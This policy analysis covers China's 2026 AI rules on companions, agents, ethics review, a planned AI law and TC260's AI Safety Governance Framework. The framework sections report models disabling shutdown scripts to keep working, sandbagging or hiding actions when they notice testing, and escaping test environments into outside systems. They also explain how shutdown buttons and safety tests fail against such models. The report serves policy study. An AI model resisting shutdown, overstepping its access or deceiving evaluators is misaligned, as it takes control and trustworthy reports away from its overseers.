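An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or relative. The CAC published draft measures on such services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final measures with four other bodies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, contains all 32 articles.

The main harms are emotional dependence, manipulation and suicide. Chinese policy discussions often cite the American service Character.ai, which families have sued over the deaths of young users, although China had seen no comparably publicised case when the Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysed the draft. A hospital team in Wenzhou surveyed more than 40,000 local schoolchildren and found that excessive AI use disrupted normal life for about 13%, according to Zhejiang Daily's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026). That figure covers all AI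 use, so it doesn't establish how much harm companions do. In another survey, over a fifth of students said they wanted to talk only to AI when something troubled them.

Companies may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Article 10 also bans design goals such as replacing social contact and encouraging addiction. The more specific duties depend on the user's behavior and age.

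| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone uses the service | Make clear that the user is talking to AI |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user of the time, and again every two hours |
| Signs of dependence or addiction | Show a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from AI |
| Extreme distress | Generate calming messages and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or a major financial loss | Step in with help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
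| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the conversation |
| The user is a minor | Offer no virtual partners or relatives, and switch to a mode for minors |
| The user is under 14 | Get a parent's or guardian's consent for any other companion service |

The company has to collect the user's age and a guardian's or emergency contact's details at registration so that it can make the emergency call. In the mode for minors, parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending. The company must also get separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from anyone's chats, unless a law or State Council regulation provides otherwise.

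A company must assess its service before launch, after a major technical change, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Unlike the tests for ordinary chatbots, the assessment covers how well the company recognises users in crisis, how long people spend on the service and how old users are. The provincial CAC office reviews the assessment reports every year and can inspect the company on site.

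If no higher law provides a penalty, regulators can warn a company that breaks the rules, order corrections and require it to stop registering users. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and can add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (up to about US$28,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. For a company with a million users, an order to stop the service is a much greater threat than these fines.

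The most contested part of the measures is their scope. Article 2 of the CAC's draft covered products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final text covers only "continuous" emotional interaction, and it exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless they involve such interaction. Zhang (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, objects that people also become dependent on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so defining the scope by type of service may miss many people at risk. Zhang also doubts that anyone can apply the bans on excessive flattery and induced dependence.

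The first objection is serious, but the wording gives the CAC a possible answer. The exemption depends on whether continuous emotional interaction takes place, so the CAC could argue that a work assistant loses it once many people use it as a confidant. The company would then have to look into private conversations to find out how customers use the product. The second objection is harder to answer. A regulator can easily check for a two-hour reminder, but no agreed test separates a warm chatbot from one that fosters dependence, so companies will probably put most of their effort into what inspectors can check.

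Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise how the measures identify vulnerable people. They propose considering a user's mental state, and separating the duties of companies that provide a companion directly from the duties of those that provide one indirectly. According to Han Kun, the CAC is also preparing rules on digital humans, the virtual figures that present programmes or sell goods.

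### Agents

An agent that manages someone's email and bank account can do harm by sending a message or moving money, even if it never produces forbidden text. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT published guidelines on agents, formally called implementation opinions, as part of the AI Plus programme (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). A CAC official said that agents' autonomy and high level of access had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control", in Sinocism's translation of the interview. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

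They ask for the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. If a company's agent starts deleting customer records while tidying up old files, for example, monitoring software has to detect the deletions, and a person or another program has to pause the agent or correct its instructions. If that fails, the company cuts off the agent's access to the database, and afterwards it restores the records from a backup. The company has to set up all of these measures in advance.

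The guidelines also give users the final say over an agent's decisions. For a purchase, this might mean a confirmation screen. It is harder to arrange when an agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour. Users who have to approve every step will soon stop reading the requests, but if they approve only the overall goal, they will have little idea of what the agent does to reach it. The principle is only useful if somebody decides which steps are important enough to need approval.

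"Operational loss of control" seems broader and more ordinary than loss of control as discussed in frontier AI risk. It would cover an agent that exceeds its permissions because of a software fault or an attack, even if an engineer could switch it off at once. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) lists data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system failures among the problems that the guidelines address. Still, dealing with an agent that worked around its restrictions would require the same four abilities. Discovery would be the hardest, because such an agent might hide what it was doing, and recovery would be impossible if it had caused irreversible harm.

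The guidelines are not binding. A company that ignored them would break no rule unless it also violated an existing law, such as one on personal information or content. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions that prepare for regulation. Stricter filing, testing and certification are planned for sensitive sectors such as finance, healthcare and the courts, according to *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), but these requirements still have to be written into rules or standards. TC260 covers agents in more technical detail in an appendix to version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which isn't binding either.

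Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups the agent guidelines with the companion and ethics rules as part of a shift towards more detailed and operational regulation. That description is premature for agents, because there is no binding standard yet for the ability to stop one. The guidelines are also at least as much about promotion as about safety. The government more broadly aims for 70% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026).

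### Ethics review of research

The rules on chatbots and companions apply to services offered to the public, while ethics review starts earlier, during research and development. China adopted general rules on ethics review in science and technology in 2023, and ten government bodies followed with trial measures specifically for AI. They issued these on 20 March 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and published them in early April. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes the purpose as ensuring that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Party.

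Companies, universities and research institutes that develop AI must set up ethics committees, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). Under the draft, those unable to conduct a review could hand it to an outside ethics service centre. There are four procedures: general, simplified for low-risk work, expert review and emergency review. Expert review is compulsory for three kinds of project, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* explains:

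- systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, psychological state or health
- systems that can shape public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety is at stake

Suppose a Chinese company wants to develop software that adjusts intensive-care patients' drug doses without waiting for a doctor. Its own committee reviews the plan first. Geopolitechs' *China releases draft technology ethics* lists the draft rules' review questions, including whether the algorithm is fair, whether people can interrupt or direct the system when something goes wrong, and whether they can trace a decision to its cause. The final version keeps fairness and controllability as central criteria and adds details such as how developers choose training data, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Because the software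 would make highly autonomous decisions about patients' health, the competent authorities must also organise a second review by outside experts before a final decision.

This partly closes the gap that the generative AI measures left for unreleased models. A developer of a large general-purpose model would probably need expert review during development, since almost any capable chatbot can influence public opinion. The experts could then ask whether people would be able to control the model. But a model's capability doesn't trigger the review by itself. A coding agent that its developer uses only internally might not count as able to mobilise the public or as working in a safety-critical setting, even if it were the most capable system in the country.

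The consequences of skipping the review are also unclear. The ten bodies issued the ethics measures as a notice, whereas the measures on AI companions came as a formal order, so the ethics measures probably can't create penalties of their own. The filing system puts more pressure on companies, because they have to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A company that ignored the requirement could therefore be unable to launch. A laboratory that doesn't release its model has nothing to file, and a committee that the laboratory appointed largely decides whether its project goes to the outside experts.

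## The planned national AI law

China's AI rules come mostly from the CAC and the ministries, which can't create heavy new duties on their own authority. A national law could require a laboratory to get a permit before training a dangerous model, even one it never releases, or settle which ministry is in charge. The State Council said in 2023 that it would work on an AI law, and Chinese scholars have since written several complete drafts. As of November 2026, the government had published neither an official draft nor a date for one.

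### Where the project stands

The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plan for 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). These annual plans list the bills that the State Council intends to prepare, some of which stall for years. The AI law was listed again in 2024 but not in 2025, when the State Council promised only to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean amending other laws. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, a lawyers' overview, describes this as a shift from a standalone law towards working within the existing legal system.

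Delegates to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, have repeatedly proposed an AI law, but its committees' reports on the 2025 proposals contained no meaningful news about one, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

The comprehensive law returned to the government's agenda in 2026. In March, justice minister He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation (Xinhua's *Minister*, 2026). The State Council's plan of 11 May went slightly further and promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation itself, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). On 31 July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said that work on the "AI Law" would speed up (IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). In October, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's plan for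 2026 to 2030 put AI first in a list of "basic" laws to advance (Beijing News's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发*, 2026). On 3 November, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng repeated the promise and added that officials would first sum up China's experience of governing AI, according to Caixin. The law may well therefore consolidate existing rules more than it creates new ones.

None of these officials gave a date. The best evidence on timing is the NPC Standing Committee's plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), which sorts bills by how close they are to a vote. It lists 15 bills for further debate in 2026 and 19 for a first reading, and AI is in neither group. AI comes at the end of a third group, the preparatory projects, after 22 named laws. There, the "healthy development of AI" is one of four broad topics on which "the relevant parties" should speed up research and drafting. The committee will schedule a review "as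 circumstances allow".

The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, so a bill that arrived early in 2027 and went through the normal three debates could hardly pass before the middle of that year and would probably take longer. But the plan lets the committee add bills at short notice to carry out the Party leadership's decisions, so the Politburo could move faster if it were determined to.

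### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

While the AI law was off the State Council's list, the Standing Committee took the much smaller step of amending the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment, adopted in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, put AI safety into a statute for the first time, as Chambers notes. Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article's second paragraph encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

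These commitments are all the state's, so a company can't violate the article. Nobody has tried to impose anything close to a licence for training, so it is uncertain how heavy a duty the departments could base on one general sentence about supervision.

### Three drafts by scholars

Chinese lawmakers sometimes borrow from scholars' drafts, but not reliably. DigiChina gives the example of the personal information law. A government office asked a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, to work on the subject, and it produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft appears in the law that took effect in 2021. The scholars' drafts of an AI law are better evidence of what influential lawyers consider reasonable than of what the government will do.

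| Draft | Led by | Published | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model law | Zhou Hui, CASS | Version 1.0 in August 2023, version 2.0 in April 2024 | Permits for activities on a "negative list" |
| Scholars' draft | Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law | March 2024 | Special attention to "critical AI", with detailed rules on liability |
| Zhejiang draft | Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes | September 2026 | User rights, and fewer overlapping procedures for companies |

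The CASS model law is the strictest of the three on licensing. The government would draw up a negative list of risky kinds of AI, and anyone would need a permit to develop or provide something on the list. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English version. Version 2.0 keeps the list and combines it with a record-keeping system, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

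The system's reach would depend on what goes on the list, which the draft doesn't specify. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, complained in DigiChina's forum that the text didn't make clear how officials would compile the list or how the permits would relate to ethics reviews. A short list, limited to models that can design pathogens, for example, would leave most companies unaffected. But if the list included every chatbot able to sway public opinion, today's filing requirement would become a licensing requirement.

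The model law also sets duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Under Article 43, an independent body with mostly external members would publish a yearly "social responsibility report" on each developer. Two other articles call for humans to control AI through oversight and technical means, including when a system operates autonomously. Zhou took these articles as a sign that Chinese experts were beginning to share foreign concerns about frontier AI risk. But a yearly report is slow when developers release new models every few months. The draft also never defines a foundation model.

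Zhang Linghan wrote the second draft with Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law and other scholars. CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, describes several situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for misuse of AI. It also allows developers to train on copyrighted material in most cases. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) highlights the draft's special attention to "critical AI", which includes AI in essential infrastructure and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size or use. The size criterion is easier to apply than a list of dangerous abilities, but it would miss a small model with one dangerous ability.

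The Zhejiang team launched its draft on 24 September 2026 after almost half a year and five rounds of revision, which cut it from 174 articles to 99, as Red Star News reported in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The draft addresses everyday disputes: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a chatbot gets something wrong, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. It therefore takes the opposite approach to licensing from the model law.

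Sun Xiaoxia, who spoke to Red Star News about the draft, explains this with a play on the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng* (智能). On this view, risk comes from a mismatch between a system's power to act (*neng*), its understanding (*zhi*) and the task that people give it. An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), uses the same idea to argue against early, strict and across-the-board regulation, because a law built around a list of fears would treat very different systems alike. The idea also has some merit for frontier AI risk, since an agent with broad access and poor judgement is a mismatch that should worry a regulator. It works less well for misuse, because a model that helps a competent criminal write malware may understand the task perfectly.

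The drafts also differ on the choice of regulator, which is the most political question. The first version of the model law proposed a national AI office. This office would take power from the CAC, the NDRC and several ministries, which have no obvious reason to agree. The Zhejiang draft's proposal to reduce duplicate compliance work for companies would require smaller concessions from them, because it wouldn't necessarily remove any ministry's responsibilities.

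Suppose a company in Shenzhen is training a model, for internal use only, that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. At present, the company may have to pass an ethics review but does not have to file anything. The model law would require it to get a permit before training if the negative list included such models. Zhang's draft could place the model in the critical category because of its size, regardless of its capabilities.

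### Liability without an AI law

The courts have already answered some of the drafters' questions. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion to guide judges across the country on AI disputes. Shen Weixing, head of Tsinghua University's institute for AI and law, explained it to CCTV. A company is liable for harm only if it was at fault. When a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller share the damages according to their responsibility, or equally if nobody can work out the shares. Anyone who makes a digital double of a real person needs that person's authorisation.

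The opinion also exempts open-source developers from liability because, Shen argues, they give their work away and can't control what others do with it later. Both of the 2024 drafts would also reduce these developers' liability, so the idea has wide support among Chinese lawyers. The rule is sensible for a volunteer who publishes a small program, but it is more troubling for the most capable open-weight models, because experts worry about exactly this lack of control after release. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. No one can reduce that risk after release, and the exemption weakens the developer's incentive to reduce it beforehand.

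Shen said the biggest controversy during drafting was the fear that rules would hold back the technology. The court answered that clear rules work like a seat belt. But liability applies only after an accident, and a company couldn't pay for some kinds of accident.

### The case for waiting

Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at CASS, gave the fullest defence of the present approach in an interview with Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi argues that narrow rules have dealt with real problems, and that AI in a hospital has so little in common with AI in a bank that a law for both would end up as vague principles. In Zhi's view, court cases and local laws can meanwhile provide experience for a national law. Xinhua's magazine *Outlook* likewise presents local AI legislation as a way to explore approaches to national safety rules. Regulators of self-driving cars and financial AI have already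 moved from local pilots to national standards, as *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

Another advantage of measures is that they are faster to make than laws. The CAC finished its chatbot measures three months after the draft, whereas the personal information law took more than fifteen years from the first draft by scholars. If the Standing Committee had passed an AI law in 2023, it would probably have focused the law on chatbots and would now have to amend it to cover agents.

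Zhi would pass a general law once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. These conditions are reasonable, but it's hard to see when anybody could say the first had been met. Experts interviewed by the prosecutors' newspaper Procuratorate Daily, in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), brought up the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to regulate early on, when nobody knows what it will do, but by the time people know, changing it has become very expensive.

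### The case for acting

Wang Yi, also at CASS, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang calls for a dedicated law whose purpose is public trust. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu and Zhang (2024) list five faults of the present system, including an unclear regulator. They want a law with a general part, specific parts and a clear safety floor, but warn against treating everything as a security matter. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Procuratorate Daily that developers should bear more legal responsibility and that work on the law should advance steadily.

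The low rank of the current rules also causes practical problems. The lawyer Zeng Lin told the same newspaper that judges can use the generative AI measures to decide how careful a company should have been, but can't base a copyright ruling directly on them. Even Zhi thinks the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment should move to a higher level of law when the time is right, to give them more authority.

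The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that a law should set a framework that specifies which values everybody must take into account, who decides which questions, and by what procedure. Departments could then keep revising the details at their usual speed. Such a law would address most of the concern about rigidity, and it could still require testing of the most capable models before training or internal use. The State Council could create such a requirement sooner by issuing an administrative regulation, which doesn't need a vote in the legislature.

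Either document might not contain that duty. Chinese arguments for a law are mostly about copyright, liability and overlapping ministries. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) summarises Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years in English. They are the flow of data and computing power, better filing and assessment, clearer liability and links to global governance, and they do not include dangerous capabilities.

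## The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains Chinese officials' fullest discussion of dangerous AI capabilities, but it isn't binding. The standards committee TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, each listing the risks of AI and proposing measures against them. The 2024 version treated loss of control as a future possibility, while the 2026 version described models that had refused to shut down and had broken out of test environments. Some of the framework's concerns about everyday harms have since been included in binding rules, but its proposals on frontier AI risk have mostly remained advisory.

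### Who wrote it

| Version | Released | Who organised the drafting | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | A list of risks and countermeasures, with loss of control as a future scenario |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre | Open-weight models, effects on jobs, risk grading, principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | AI agents, robots, self-improving AI, regulatory sandboxes |

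The CAC guided the work each time. Some of the companies that would have to carry out the measures helped write them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the drafters of version 2.0 thanked Alibaba and Huawei, among many others. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

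State media sometimes make the framework sound more official than it is. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) attributes version 2.0 to "the Chinese government". The CAC's announcement, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document of TC260. The CAC and a large group of experts support the framework, but it doesn't commit the State Council or the Politburo to anything.

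Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was meant mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The CAC released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. The first version had also already led to work on domestic standards. Some readers treat the framework as diplomacy because TC260 publishes it in English as well as Chinese. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks the English text of version 3.0 is clearly meant for Western audiences. But the two earlier versions also had official English translations, so the translation is weak evidence of any change in 2026. The release timing and the standards work are better evidence of the main audience, though the CAC may well want foreigners to read the document too.

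### How the framework works

The drafters of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sort risks into three groups:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Examples are invented answers, biased training data and stolen model weights.
- Application risks arise when people use AI, whether by mistake or with bad intentions. This group includes risks from agents, robots and cyberattacks.
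- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, up to AI that escapes human control.

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says the first version focused on inherent and application risks and the second added derivative risks. Geopolitechs finds all three types of risk in version 1.0. The difference is mostly in the labels, since the drafters had already mentioned effects on jobs and education in 2024.

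The framework matches each group of risks with a set of technical measures. A chapter on governance then covers laws and standards, the state's own capacity, sandboxes, management and international consensus. The framework also gives separate guidance to model developers, application builders, operators and users, which came to more than 30 measures in version 2.0, according to Geopolitechs. For example, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model if a newer one is damaged, companies deploying a model should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs so they can find out when a problem began.

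The framework's list of risks is very broad, partly because *anquan* covers both safety and security. It includes models that deceive their testers. Under inherent risks, TC260 also complains that "some countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which an American official would call trade policy. The framework doesn't rank the risks. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly 30 in version 2.0 and wondered how the Party would choose among them, since control of political content had driven the binding rules until then.

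In the principles, TC260 repeats that development and security deserve equal weight, but in the same sentence it calls innovation and development the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the starting point and the goal. Both a company that wanted to release a powerful model early and a cautious regulator could quote this sentence to support their position.

### Loss of control

The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework contained what AsiaOne describes as China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework. It did not rule out that a future AI could acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, though it presented this as a distant possibility.

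The 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, whom Sheehan and Singer quote, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes, because it brought existential risks into policy.

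Version 3.0 moves the concern to the preface. TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which is then even better at building its successor. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology will develop beyond what people can foresee and control.

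A less dramatic but perhaps more important passage in the list of inherent risks says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system privileges and outside resources without permission, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports of models doing such things. Some changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after an order to shut down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and then broke into real outside systems. The note names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

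A model may disable a shutdown script only because shutting down would prevent it from completing its task, so this behaviour doesn't depend on self-awareness or a wish for power. That makes the risk much easier to regulate, because an inspector can check whether a model stops when instructed without having to determine whether it is self-aware, which nobody knows how to do.

To prevent loss of control, the AI Safety Governance Framework first recommends that developers build human control into the critical stages of a system, so that humans keep the final decision. This recommendation comes first in an appendix on trustworthy AI that was added in version 2.0. For "extreme situations", the appendix proposes circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control, which lets a person stop it at once. For example, if a coding agent restricted to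 its company's network tries to contact an outside server, a circuit breaker could cut its connection, and an engineer could then shut it down before anyone knows why it made the attempt.

Version 3.0's governance principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The framework also calls for research on shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

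The boxed note raises doubts about whether the switch would work. If a model can edit its own shutdown script, a stop button is useful only when the model has no access to the button or the software behind it. For an AI office assistant, an engineer can arrange this by running the stop command on a separate machine. This is much harder for an agent that maintains the company's servers, because the agent needs broad access to do its job. If a model copied itself, stopping one copy would also leave the others running.

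Testing has a similar weakness. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and reviews or spot checks by regulators. These extra checks help if a company might cheat, but they help much less if the model itself behaves well whenever it notices it is being tested. TC260 understands this problem well, and writes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests. But the remedies it recommends work best on models that don't resist them.

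### Weapons

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered the risk that AI would make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for these weapons and for missiles. Here "loss of control" means that the knowledge spreads to the wrong people, even though the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it some knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. A particular concern is that terrorists could use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and works them into its answer.

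One of the proposed countermeasures is to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training set. This is sensible, but it does not address retrieval, the route that worried the drafters most, because a model with retrieval can look up what its developer left out. Deciding what to remove is also difficult. A paper on how a virus infects cells may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and a model trained without any such papers would be of little use in medicine. Developers would also need to test whether the finished model can still help with a weapon, which the standard tests for filing a chatbot do not cover.

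### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have become far more prominent in the framework. Version 1.0 listed the use of AI to automate attacks among many application risks. Version 3.0 makes the impact on cybersecurity its own category and divides it into three problems. First, AI lets an attacker with little skill carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, defences that rely on fixed rules and known malware samples may stop working against attacks that adapt. Third, an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack, and act on it, without anybody asking it to.

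That last problem combines cyber risk with loss of control. No criminal is involved, and a filter for malicious requests would miss it because the request was innocent. According to a second boxed note, the problem can arise when developers give an agent access to networks, programs and files without properly constraining, isolating and monitoring it. Faulty reasoning can then lead directly to a real action.

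Fear of American models is probably one reason for this new emphasis. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, AsiaOne reported. The framework likewise warns that the uneven development of AI will upset the balance of cyber capabilities. A government could hold that view without caring much whether its own companies' models are safe. The passage on agents that attack unprompted is harder to explain this way, because it applies equally to a Chinese model working for a Chinese company.

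### Open-weight models

According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The subject was delicate because Chinese companies release many of these models and the government has generally supported them. Version 2.0 warned that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product built on it, and that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its only countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread, without specifying who should do this. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it does not address the risk from criminals.

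The version of the framework published a year later describes the technical problem more exactly. It says that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that a developer cannot repair every copy after release. If a Chinese company discovers that an open model it has released can help somebody make a pathogen, it can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the original can keep using it.

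Alongside these, TC260 lists the faults of closed models: their developers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. The criticism is fair, and it also suits Chinese developers, whose main American competitors sell closed models. But the developer of a closed model can still change its safeguards or withdraw the service, an option that matters for frontier AI risk and that developers give up when they release an open model. Wen says version 3.0 calls for stronger management of open-source safety. That management would have to start before release to deal with the most dangerous cases.

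### Grading a system

TC260 introduced risk grading in 2025 and kept it in version 3.0, which has an appendix on the grading principles. A system's grade depends on where and how widely people use it and how intelligent it is. Officials and companies then match their precautions to the grade. The drafters expect each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme, which Sheehan and Singer call "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

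A hypothetical bank is testing an agent that pays customers' bills and moves their savings between accounts. The table compares this trial with a national launch of the agent and with a model that an AI company uses only for its own research.

| Factor | Bank's trial | National launch | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people use it | Personal finance | Personal finance | AI research |
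| Level of intelligence | Plans and makes payments | The same | The company's most capable model |
| Scale | 500 customers | 20 million customers | 300 engineers |

The bank's agent would deserve a fairly high grade even during the trial, because it can lose people's money and takes several steps without asking. It should get a higher grade at the national launch, even with the same software, because one bad update could then affect millions of accounts at once. If the bank made customers confirm every payment, the agent would be less independent, so the bank could argue for a lower grade and the precautions could be lighter.

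The research model is harder to grade. It scores high on intelligence but has few users and no customers, so a regulator who weighted the three factors equally might grade it below the bank's agent. Yet recursive self-improvement, a concern raised in the preface, would most likely begin with a model like this. The scheme suits ordinary products well, but to address frontier AI risk, it would have to give any model with very high intelligence a high grade, regardless of the other two factors.

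### Agents, robots and sandboxes

Wen explains the new attention to agents by saying that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what it does online now affects the physical world. TC260 lists four kinds of risk for agents. An office agent that pays a company's invoices could run into all of them:

- Identity and permissions: a thief steals the agent's login, or a manager has given it access to the whole payroll.
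- Reasoning and planning: an employee tells it to "clear" the old invoices, and it deletes them instead of paying them.
- Tools: a plug-in that somebody has tampered with returns the wrong bank account number.
- Memory: an attacker plants a false supplier in its records, and the agent is still sending money there weeks later.

A chatbot with the same flaws would give a wrong answer that a person might notice, but the agent has already made the payment. Ordinary security practices, such as giving the agent access only to the accounts it needs, help with most of these problems. They help least when the agent misunderstands an instruction, because it has permission to do what it does.

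The appendix on managing agent risks is the longest of the three. It takes up nine of the document's 48 pages of Chinese text, compared with three for grading and two for trustworthy AI. It was published four months after the guidelines on agents, which are also voluntary.

The framework lists separate risks for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. A blocked or spoofed sensor can make a robot misjudge its position, and an invented answer that would be harmless on a screen can injure someone if a surgical robot acts on it. People may also become emotionally dependent on care robots. In warehouses and drone fleets, one faulty machine can make others fail.

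The regulatory sandbox is a measure to support development. Sandboxes generally let a company try out a new product under official supervision and within agreed limits, with some protection from the usual penalties if something goes wrong. TC260 wants them to give new technology room for errors and corrections. A hospital, for example, might test a diagnostic agent in two wards while officials watch the results and can end the trial. The bank in the earlier example could run its 500-customer trial the same way.

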